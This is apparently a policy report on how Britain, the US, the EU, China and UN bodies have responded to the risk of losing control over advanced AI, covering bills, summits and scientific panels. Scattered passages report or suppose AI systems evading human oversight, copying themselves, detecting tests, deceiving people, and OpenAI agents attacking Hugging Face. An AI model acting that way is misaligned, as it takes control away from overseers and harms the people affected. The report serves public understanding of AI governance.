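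Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in a speech that month, though he added that people need not lose sleep over it yet. In November he turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests models and researches their dangers, including loss of control. The institute is not a regulator and has no power to delay a release. Companies let it test their models voluntarily.

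In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones later complained that the change muddled two distinct concepts. The institute continued to work on loss of control, and its main funding programme for research on controlling AI began after the renaming. If anything, the change moved the institute further from work on present harms.

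In its 2024 election manifesto, the UK Labour Party promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer words, but eighteen months later the government had not published a draft bill or a consultation.

### The Lords debates of January 2026

The House of Lords discussed superintelligence three times in January 2026. The Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened the debate on 8 January (Hansard, 2026). He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to champion an international prohibition. He cited a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, about autonomous AI systems that may evade human oversight. The House of Lords Library had prepared a briefing for peers that included a section on loss of control.

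Most speakers shared at least part of Fairfax's concern, but they wanted different things. Lord Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power stations do. Baroness Kidron worried more about Britain's reliance on a few American suppliers. She argued that AI would evade control because people had designed systems for which nobody was responsible, rather than because it suddenly became clever. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence and talked mainly about power cuts and undersea cables.

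Baroness Harding suggested copying the Warnock inquiry of 1982 to 1984, which worked out what scientists should be allowed to do with human embryos. It proposed a 14-day limit on research when embryos could survive in a laboratory for only about two days. The limit has lasted forty years, which makes it a useful precedent for setting a rule before the technology needs one. But nobody has found a measure of how close a model is to superintelligence that an inspector could check as easily as a number of days.

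Fairfax thanked the campaign group ControlAI for help with his speech, and Baroness Ritchie credited its briefings for her claim that no technical solution was in sight. The similarity of some speeches is therefore weaker evidence of independent opinion in the Lords than it seems. Some of the evidence was also imprecise. Fairfax said Amodei had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25%, but Amodei gave that range for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, which includes disasters that humanity would survive.

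Lord Leong, who replied for the government, did not accept any of Fairfax's three requests. He told peers that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and that the government thought existing regulators should regulate most AI where people use it. He doubted a single bill could cover everything. When Clement-Jones asked whether this gave developers of general models a free pass, Leong answered that ministers were still working out at which level to regulate.

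On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked directly about superintelligence. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that its definition and feasibility were both debated, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Hunt pointed out that AISI had warned of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Lloyd said the government took the institute's research very seriously, but she declined to say whether a bill was coming.

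Her reply was accurate, since people do disagree about both questions, but it was more hesitant than her written answer of November 2025 (available on Parallel Parliament), in which she said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". Ministers regularly plan for floods and epidemics that may never come, though uncertainty about whether a danger is real can justify a modest response. The lack of a definition is a more serious obstacle to a ban, as it was for the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

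Peers returned to the subject on 29 January, when Hunt led a debate on an international moratorium. Clement-Jones, whose speech appears in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), attacked the government's preference for regulating how AI is used. "You cannot regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator", he argued, so the rules have to apply while companies are developing superintelligence. This follows if superintelligence would escape control, but it is not an argument against regulating today's AI by its uses.

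He also cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, as proof that countries can agree quickly. He claimed that every country signed it within two years, but universal ratification took until 2009. The treaty also had an advantage that a ban on superintelligence would lack, because chemical companies could develop substitutes and keep selling refrigerators. Few AI companies would consider a less capable system a substitute for the one they wanted to build.

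### A new prime minister and a warning

Andy Burnham became UK prime minister in July 2026, shortly before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. His government's first moves were inconsistent. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as wanting to lead on regulation but unable to agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

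That month ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly meant to protect essential services from hackers. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. She criticised the government for introducing it so quietly. An MP had separately proposed a "kill switch" amendment to the same bill, and wrote in PoliticsHome that the power was necessary but would not solve the deeper problem of systems cleverer than the people guarding them.

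The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Nobody has the legal power to demand access to a model, verify a developer's safety claims or halt unsafe development, and companies don't have to report near misses. The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It also wanted a regulator separate from AISI, with powers to pause risky training and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

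Keeping the tester separate from the regulator has a practical advantage because AISI depends on companies sharing information, and they might share less with an agency that could fine them. The committee also wanted the safeguards to apply before deployment, which would matter for loss of control because a model might escape even if the company never meant to sell it.

The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's main conclusion. The institute believed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI on its current course could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. It also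 thought AI had come much closer in recent months to improving itself without human involvement.

Burnham presented this to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. He said the world was approaching a tipping point, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. Britain presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI that November. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government lists four guardrails:

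- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays away from bad actors.

Only the guardrail on stepping in is specifically about loss of control. The announcement also covers cyberattacks and government computer systems, and does not mention extinction. Sunak was more explicit about extinction in 2023, but Burnham had a stronger warning from his own scientists and treated the matter as more urgent.

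Burnham indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a domestic AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for such a bill. Parliament's human rights committee had also called for legislation in September, and ministers replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators.

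This order makes some sense, because most of the leading developers are American and a strict British law might lead them to do the work elsewhere. But a government that already proposes to inspect companies anywhere in the world cannot easily say that it must wait for the G20. Britain could also set duties for developers on its own soil, including Google DeepMind in London, and offer them to other countries as an example. In December 2026 Britain had a large public institute and a prime minister who had made human control his main G20 goal, but it had placed no binding duty on the developers of advanced models.

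### Washington: an order, its repeal and an accord

The United States imposed a binding reporting duty on AI developers early and then removed it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered general models that could seriously threaten security or public safety, for example by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or using deception to evade human control. Under a Cold War law on defence production, the government required developers to report their plans for training the largest models and the results of their safety tests. This applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was probably more than any company had used for a model at that time.

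Developers had to report, but they didn't need permission and could train a model no matter how badly it did in the tests. Reporting was still a legal duty, and officials imposed it partly because of loss of control, so the order belongs at the binding level. The commerce department also founded the US AI Safety Institute at about the same time as Britain founded its own.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which also ended the reporting duty. That June his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. We can't infer much about its work from the new name, because Trump and his officials now use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.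 Most of the official American texts with the word in their titles are not about superintelligence under the definition that Bostrom made standard.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", as Global News reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. He had written earlier that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

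A week after the UN speech, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee safety. The Associated Press described this as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it, so it ranks as a voluntary pledge on the four-level scale. It may still help, because a company that has hired an auditor will find it harder to claim later that audits are impossible.

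Trump had also announced an AI Force and a federal AI "czar", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the force, which he now called the Super Intelligence Force. Since the testing centre's staff now answer to the White House too, the president has closer control over the government's AI work, but none of this imposes any duty on developers.

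### The American states

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also assess the risk that a model they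 use internally will evade their oversight, and report to the state within 15 days any loss of control that injures or kills someone. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

This binding duty covers loss of control, but its threshold of 50 victims is far below an existential catastrophe. A prosecutor can prove a disaster of that size, and a state can recover from it. Legislators may have chosen the figure because it is workable, and the same precautions could help against something much worse. But the law relies mainly on publicity. A developer can comply by writing and publishing a weak plan, and the fine is small for a company with that much revenue.

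New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has also passed an AI safety law. In December 2025, Trump tried to discourage such laws by ordering the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Californian duties remain unless a judge or Congress removes them.

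### Two bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, lawmakers in London and Washington proposed banning superintelligence outright. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the proposals to growing fears of systems that escape human control. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (MLex, 2026) reported that ControlAI had written it. More than 70 parliamentarians, about one in twenty members of the Commons and Lords, called for a ban that month. Sobel also chairs the parliamentary human rights committee, which published a report on AI six days after he introduced the bill.

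ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise, displace or get round the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention intelligence, so a court would not need to compare the system with the best human minds. But deciding whether a system could overcome those institutions in this way would probably be no easier before it had happened.

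For that reason the draft also restricts the steps that lead there, which it calls precursors. There are three kinds:

- resources, meaning computing power to begin with. Large suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers and give it to the government on request.
- skills that bring a system closer to superintelligence, namely hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions, such as filtering their training data, to avoid improving these skills.
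- "accelerants", which at first means automated AI research. This would be a crime in itself.

Suppose a London laboratory lets an AI agent decide overnight which experiments to run on the next model, and a researcher reads the results in the morning. The laboratory would probably be breaking the law if nobody had specified or approved the agent's methods before each important stage, but it might not be if the researcher had approved each stage in advance. The maximum penalty for an individual is life in prison. A company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally order the model destroyed.

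The ban on automated research targets the mechanism that Good described in 1965, and it would restrict something companies increasingly do. The rules on skills are cruder. A firm that trains AI to test its customers' security by breaking into their networks, with their consent, would be improving a hacking skill, so it might have to hold back a useful product. The draft also presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence whenever someone's work has materially improved one of these skills. Many ordinary security researchers would want legal advice as a result, although a prosecutor would still have to show that the person acted unreasonably.

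Sobel told MPs that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and that building it in Britain would mean "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills from individual members very rarely become law without the government's support.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also halt development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before such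 systems were deployed. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face what the sponsors call a corporate death penalty.

The American bill is closer to the idea of existential risk because it refers to humanity rather than the security of one country. Its sponsors want a pause now, while the British drafters would let much ordinary AI development continue. Both bills direct the government to seek international agreement, since a ban in one country would have little effect if companies built the same system elsewhere.

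Several employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-majority Congress that has struggled to agree on much smaller measures. A separate bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders that month to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, which are probably more likely to become federal law. Neither legislature has passed its ban, so for now both count as naming.

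### The European Union

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Negotiators were then finishing the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021 mainly to regulate particular uses such as hiring and policing. The proposal had no rules for general models like the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators added them.

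The final Act, from 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", defined as a large-scale risk to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that arises from the most advanced capabilities. A model is presumed to fall into this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The preamble mentions unintended problems of control, models that copy themselves and models that train other models, but not extinction.

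Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Neither the British nor the American government has equivalent powers over advanced models.

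The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code lists four systemic risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which it defines in almost the same way as AI safety researchers do. A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and should not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

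The main weakness is that the company sets its own limit and does most of the testing. The duties are also tied to models a company puts on the European market, so the Commission would probably struggle to act on an internal prototype like the one in the Hugging Face attack.

Although the EU's AI Act began with a focus on present harms, its rules for advanced models applied a year before most of its rules for high-risk uses were due, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules. A developer in Europe must therefore already assess whether people could lose control of its most capable model. The Act's main duties do not yet apply to an employer who uses hiring software, though the employer must still obey existing data protection and equality law.

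### China's texts and the dialogue with Washington

Chinese officials have written for years that AI should stay under human control. The principle appears in a set of ethical norms from 2021 and in the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which the government launched in October 2023. But "controllable" can also describe a technology that the state can supervise or that does not depend on foreign suppliers, so the word alone is weak evidence of concern about superintelligence.

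The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, issued by China's national cybersecurity standards committee in September 2024, warns that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The second edition, published a year later, includes a principle of preventing a loss of control that threatens human survival and development. This is as direct as most of the Western texts, but the framework is guidance for companies and isn't legally binding. China's binding rules on AI deal mainly with content, labelling and user protection.

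In February 2025, several universities and state-backed institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing organisations rather than a new government agency, and its combined budget is not public.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue on AI. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two leaders also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue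 and incident channel*).

Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). If a swarm of agents escaped from a laboratory in one country and started attacking computers in the other, an alert could keep the victims from mistaking the attack for a deliberate act by a foreign government.

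Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This extends a 2024 statement by Xi and Biden that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is about autonomous weapons, so it does not count as naming the risk from superintelligence. The Chinese account was broader. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" in general.

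Neither president accepted a limit on how capable AI may become, and Bessent confirmed that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Each government therefore still has a reason to develop AI as fast as it can. But the dialogue gives officials from the two leading AI countries a way to discuss loss of control, and any later agreement on limits would have to start with talks like these.

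### The first steps compared

The table lists each government's first text naming the risk, first institute and first binding duty. The British text is the most debatable entry, because the 2021 strategy refers to the risk in general terms. The table includes a binding duty if loss of control is one of the reasons for it, even when the same rule covers weapons and hacking.

| Government | First naming | First public institute | First binding duty |
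|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2016, White House report on the future of AI | AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2023 | Federal reporting duty under the 2023 order, revoked in January 2025; California's law has applied since January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 2021, *National AI Strategy* | AI Safety Institute, November 2023, from a taskforce formed that spring | None by December 2026 |
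| European Union | 2023, von der Leyen's address to the European Parliament | AI Office, 2024, which is also a regulator | AI Act's rules on systemic risk, from August 2025 |
| China | 2024, *AI Safety Governance Framework* | China AI Safety and Development Association, 2025, a network of existing institutes | None specifically about loss of control by December 2026 |

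## What the United Nations and other intergovernmental bodies have said and set up

UN bodies have discussed AI since 2013, but for the first ten years they dealt with weapons, ethics and economic development rather than superintelligence. Governments first mentioned loss of control in a joint declaration in November 2023, at a summit that Britain organised outside the UN. In September 2026 the UN's new scientific panel devoted its first thematic brief to the subject. By December 2026 governments had created a regular UN forum on AI and signed several joint calls, but no treaty limited how capable AI may become.

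### Weapons, ethics and development

The UN's discussions of AI began with weapons. In 2013 Christof Heyns, an independent expert who reported to the Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, raised the issue of autonomous weapons. Diplomats in Geneva began discussing them the next year under a treaty that restricts especially cruel weapons, such as blinding lasers. In 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree on a binding ban by 2026. In November 2026 the negotiators extended their talks to 2028 instead, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

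These talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent, though they do not explicitly address the risk from superintelligence. Diplomats can observe what autonomous weapons do, yet after twelve years they had not agreed on a binding rule. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement.

Other UN work treated AI as a tool for development. The UN's telecommunications agency has organised "AI for Good" summits since 2017 (UN Foundation, *AI Governance*, 2026). In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, told the journalist Goldberg that more governments support the recommendation than any other set of ethical principles for AI.

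UNESCO's members opposed social scoring and mass surveillance. They also wanted a person to make the final decision whenever a life was at stake or the effects might be irreversible, which would stop a hospital from letting a program choose which patients to treat. This rule is meant for situations where people are in charge but tempted to delegate, so it has little to do with a machine that nobody can switch off. The members came closest to the worry about superintelligence when they wrote that AI might, in the long term, challenge people's sense of their own agency.

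### Guterres and the Security Council in 2023

UN Secretary-General António Guterres brought the existential concern into the UN in June 2023, when he said that scientists had called AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war and that governments should take the warning seriously. On 18 July, Britain chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI. Guterres told members that the technology's own creators were warning of catastrophic and existential risks, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke directly about human extinction.

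At first Guterres only relayed what scientists had said, but at Davos in January 2024 he himself called the threats from climate change and from AI without guardrails existential. Dwan thinks the Security Council has followed the rest of the UN on AI, but it heard the argument about existential risk eight months before the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. The Council did not adopt a resolution of its own.

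Guterres also appointed an advisory body of experts. In September 2024 they recommended a scientific panel, like those on climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on its work, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. They did not yet recommend an international AI agency, but thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

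### What governments left out in 2024

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The American resolution, adopted in March, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The Chinese one, adopted in July, aimed to help poorer countries build and use AI. Neither mentions extinction or loss of control, although the American text calls for human oversight of systems that make decisions about people. In December the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by a recorded vote.

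In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, with an annex on technology, the Global Digital Compact. The Pact's opening refers to rising "catastrophic and existential risks" but doesn't connect them to AI. The Compact's passages on AI are about development and rights. The Irish Times' *A global pact to keep AI in check* (2024) quoted a draft that called for an assessment of AI's risks to "sustainable development and the wellbeing and rights of individuals".

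They did agree to set up the scientific panel and the policy dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, and the General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025.

In 2025, a group of former presidents of the UN General Assembly published an expert report that listed existential risk among the dangers of artificial general intelligence and suggested a UN convention on the technology. The group has no power over the Assembly.

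### Why safety met resistance

According to the Doha Forum, Dwan took part in the Compact talks as an adviser to the UN's technology envoy and led support for the drafting. She recalls considerable resistance to language about AI safety. Some developing countries asked whether safety was a way to deny them access to a powerful technology, and suspected that they were being offered a deal like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Under that treaty, five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the others promise not to acquire any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. A similar treaty for AI might let the United States and China keep the most capable models while other countries could use only weaker ones.

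This suspicion had some basis. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022 on security grounds, and a government that could not buy them had little reason to care which kind of safety the United States meant. But access was probably not the only reason for resistance. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes how China worked with the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, to promote strict sovereignty and non-interference in the Compact. A government can hold those principles sincerely, but they would also rule out foreign inspectors in its data centres. The UN Foundation's account mentions another group of countries that wanted light regulation to avoid discouraging innovation.

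How far the objection applies depends on the safety measure. Limits on chip sales might well slow a clinic in Nairobi that wants to run a diagnostic program. A ban on superintelligence would not affect the clinic. Shared testing could even help the clinic, because a health ministry that can test a model in its own languages can better judge whether to buy it.

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa accepts that worries about models beyond human control are legitimate. But she argues that most international efforts measure what a model can do and ignore what happens once a bank or ministry uses it, so a model can pass every safety test in California and still cause harm in Kenya. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and an automated welfare system that offers no appeal.

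She calls such harms existential for the people they affect, but Bostrom uses the word differently. Her argument is a good reason to spend more on present harms, but it is not a reason against working on loss of control, because making credit scoring fair everywhere would not change that risk.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Outside the UN, governments held a series of AI summits. In CFR's *The world is trying to govern AI*, a former negotiator for 134 developing countries says the first summit gave countries a shared vocabulary for the risks of advanced AI. Later summit declarations did not keep that vocabulary.

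| Summit | Who signed the main text | What it includes on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Possible catastrophic harm, and "unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Models that evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission |
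| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, without the United States or Britain | Nothing |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries at its release, including the United States | Reported commitments concern reskilling and energy use |

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below limits they would set themselves. This was the most demanding outcome of the summits, but it was voluntary.

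The language weakened as the number of countries grew, perhaps because a larger group has more varied priorities. The hosts' priorities also differed. France, which called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and India, which called its own the AI Impact Summit, were both more interested in investment and access than Britain had been. The American position changed too. The United States refused to sign in Paris because it thought regulation might hold back innovation. At New Delhi the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", and the next day his country's name was on the summit statement, according to Aletihad (2026). A statement that Kratsios could accept while holding that view was unlikely to restrict anyone. Stuart Russell, who campaigns for safety rules, gave the commitments only faint praise, telling reporters that they were "not completely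 inconsequential" (Dawn (2026)).

Smaller groups of rich countries followed a similar course. In October 2023 the G7 published a voluntary code for AI developers, which listed models copying themselves or training other models among the risks. In 2024 the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, added to its AI principles that people should be able to override a misbehaving system or shut it down safely. G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies at Évian in June 2026, but the leaders' texts did not mention the reporting system based on the 2023 code, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

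### The International AI Safety Report

The summits also produced a scientific report, which has outlasted the language of the first declaration. The governments at Bletchley Park asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on advanced AI. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

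The International AI Safety Report concluded in 2025 that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control. It found that experts disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Some experts thought it could end in human extinction. The report's position is weaker than the Center for AI Safety's statement because it describes the disagreement without taking a side, but it still gives officials a reason to prepare before the disagreement is settled.

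The second edition, published in February 2026, still judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but noted that some of these abilities, such as working without supervision, had improved. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes a good test result less reassuring. Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People regained control, so the attack does not contradict the report's judgement, but it is the kind of behaviour the report had advised governments to watch.

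### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel published a preliminary report in July, which the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* ranks as the most consequential document in its collection of AI policy texts. On 21 September, the panel released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risks from a loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

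Bengio co-chairs the panel, so the same scientist has led both of the main international reviews. He has also signed calls for a pause and for a prohibition. For readers who distrust his views, the two bodies are not fully independent sources, although both have many other members.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 100 countries and about 2,200 people took part, according to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Geneva Event Report*. The Dialogue is for discussion, and according to a UN account from before the event, it would not produce binding resolutions.

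Orembo reports that organisers framed the safety session around making national rules compatible, so delegates spent little time on what safety means. Scientists warned that advanced models could deceive people. Pakistan's delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and South Africa's delegate wanted rules that reflected conditions in developing countries. According to a UN transcript, Costa Rica's delegate proposed a compromise in which countries would agree, before the next Dialogue, on common terms, comparable categories of risk and incident reports that others could read. The proposal would help with loss of control if a near miss in one country warned the others, and nobody would have to give up a model.

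A contributor to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* thought the organisers had put access and opportunity ahead of safety and human rights, and had assumed that more AI is always good for poor countries.

The Dialogue's future is fairly secure formally. As Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out, the General Assembly created it, so the next Secretary-General could neglect it but cannot abolish it alone. Its funding is less secure. In 2025 Chatham House expected the UN office that runs both new bodies to depend on voluntary contributions, including some from technology companies.

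### Eight days in September

On 16 September 2026 Guterres named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality. "Runaway" suggests loss of control, but he uses "existential" loosely, since inequality is a grave problem that humanity has survived throughout recorded history. His statement counts as naming the risk, but he may not accept Bostrom's definition.

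On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The signatories wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). They wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when a model crossed a certain capability threshold.

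That last idea is the closest any group of governments has come to a mechanism for dealing with superintelligence, because it would respond to a model's capabilities before the model hurts anyone. But the signatories did not specify a threshold or create the institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 leaders at the launch and noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported that 32 states and the European Commission had signed by late November.

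Two days after the launch, France convened a Security Council meeting on AI. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", citing biological weapons and loss of control. He asked for common testing standards and international reports of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Altman said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" (The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

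Governments agreed on much less. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation and cross-border emergency measures. Kratsios, now speaking for the White House, opposed a global regulator and said that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. That is a reasonable argument for building up national expertise, as he recommended, but a poor one against international rules, because developers are already building these systems without fully understanding them.

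The meeting was a briefing, so it committed nobody to anything, and neither did the General Assembly's annual debate that week. The Assembly's president said that 128 delegations had raised AI in the debate, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, put the number at 135. Neither count shows how many speakers mentioned loss of control. Many discussed who would benefit from AI, and Trump mocked the danger.

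### The Paris Call

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought together leaders and ministers from nine governments, the UN, the OECD and seven companies, some of them by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Security, in which companies and governments made commitments in the same text. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of it. The signatories promised:

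- a common method for evaluating models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control
- early warning of serious incidents, including possible losses of control
- ways for developers to interrupt their models
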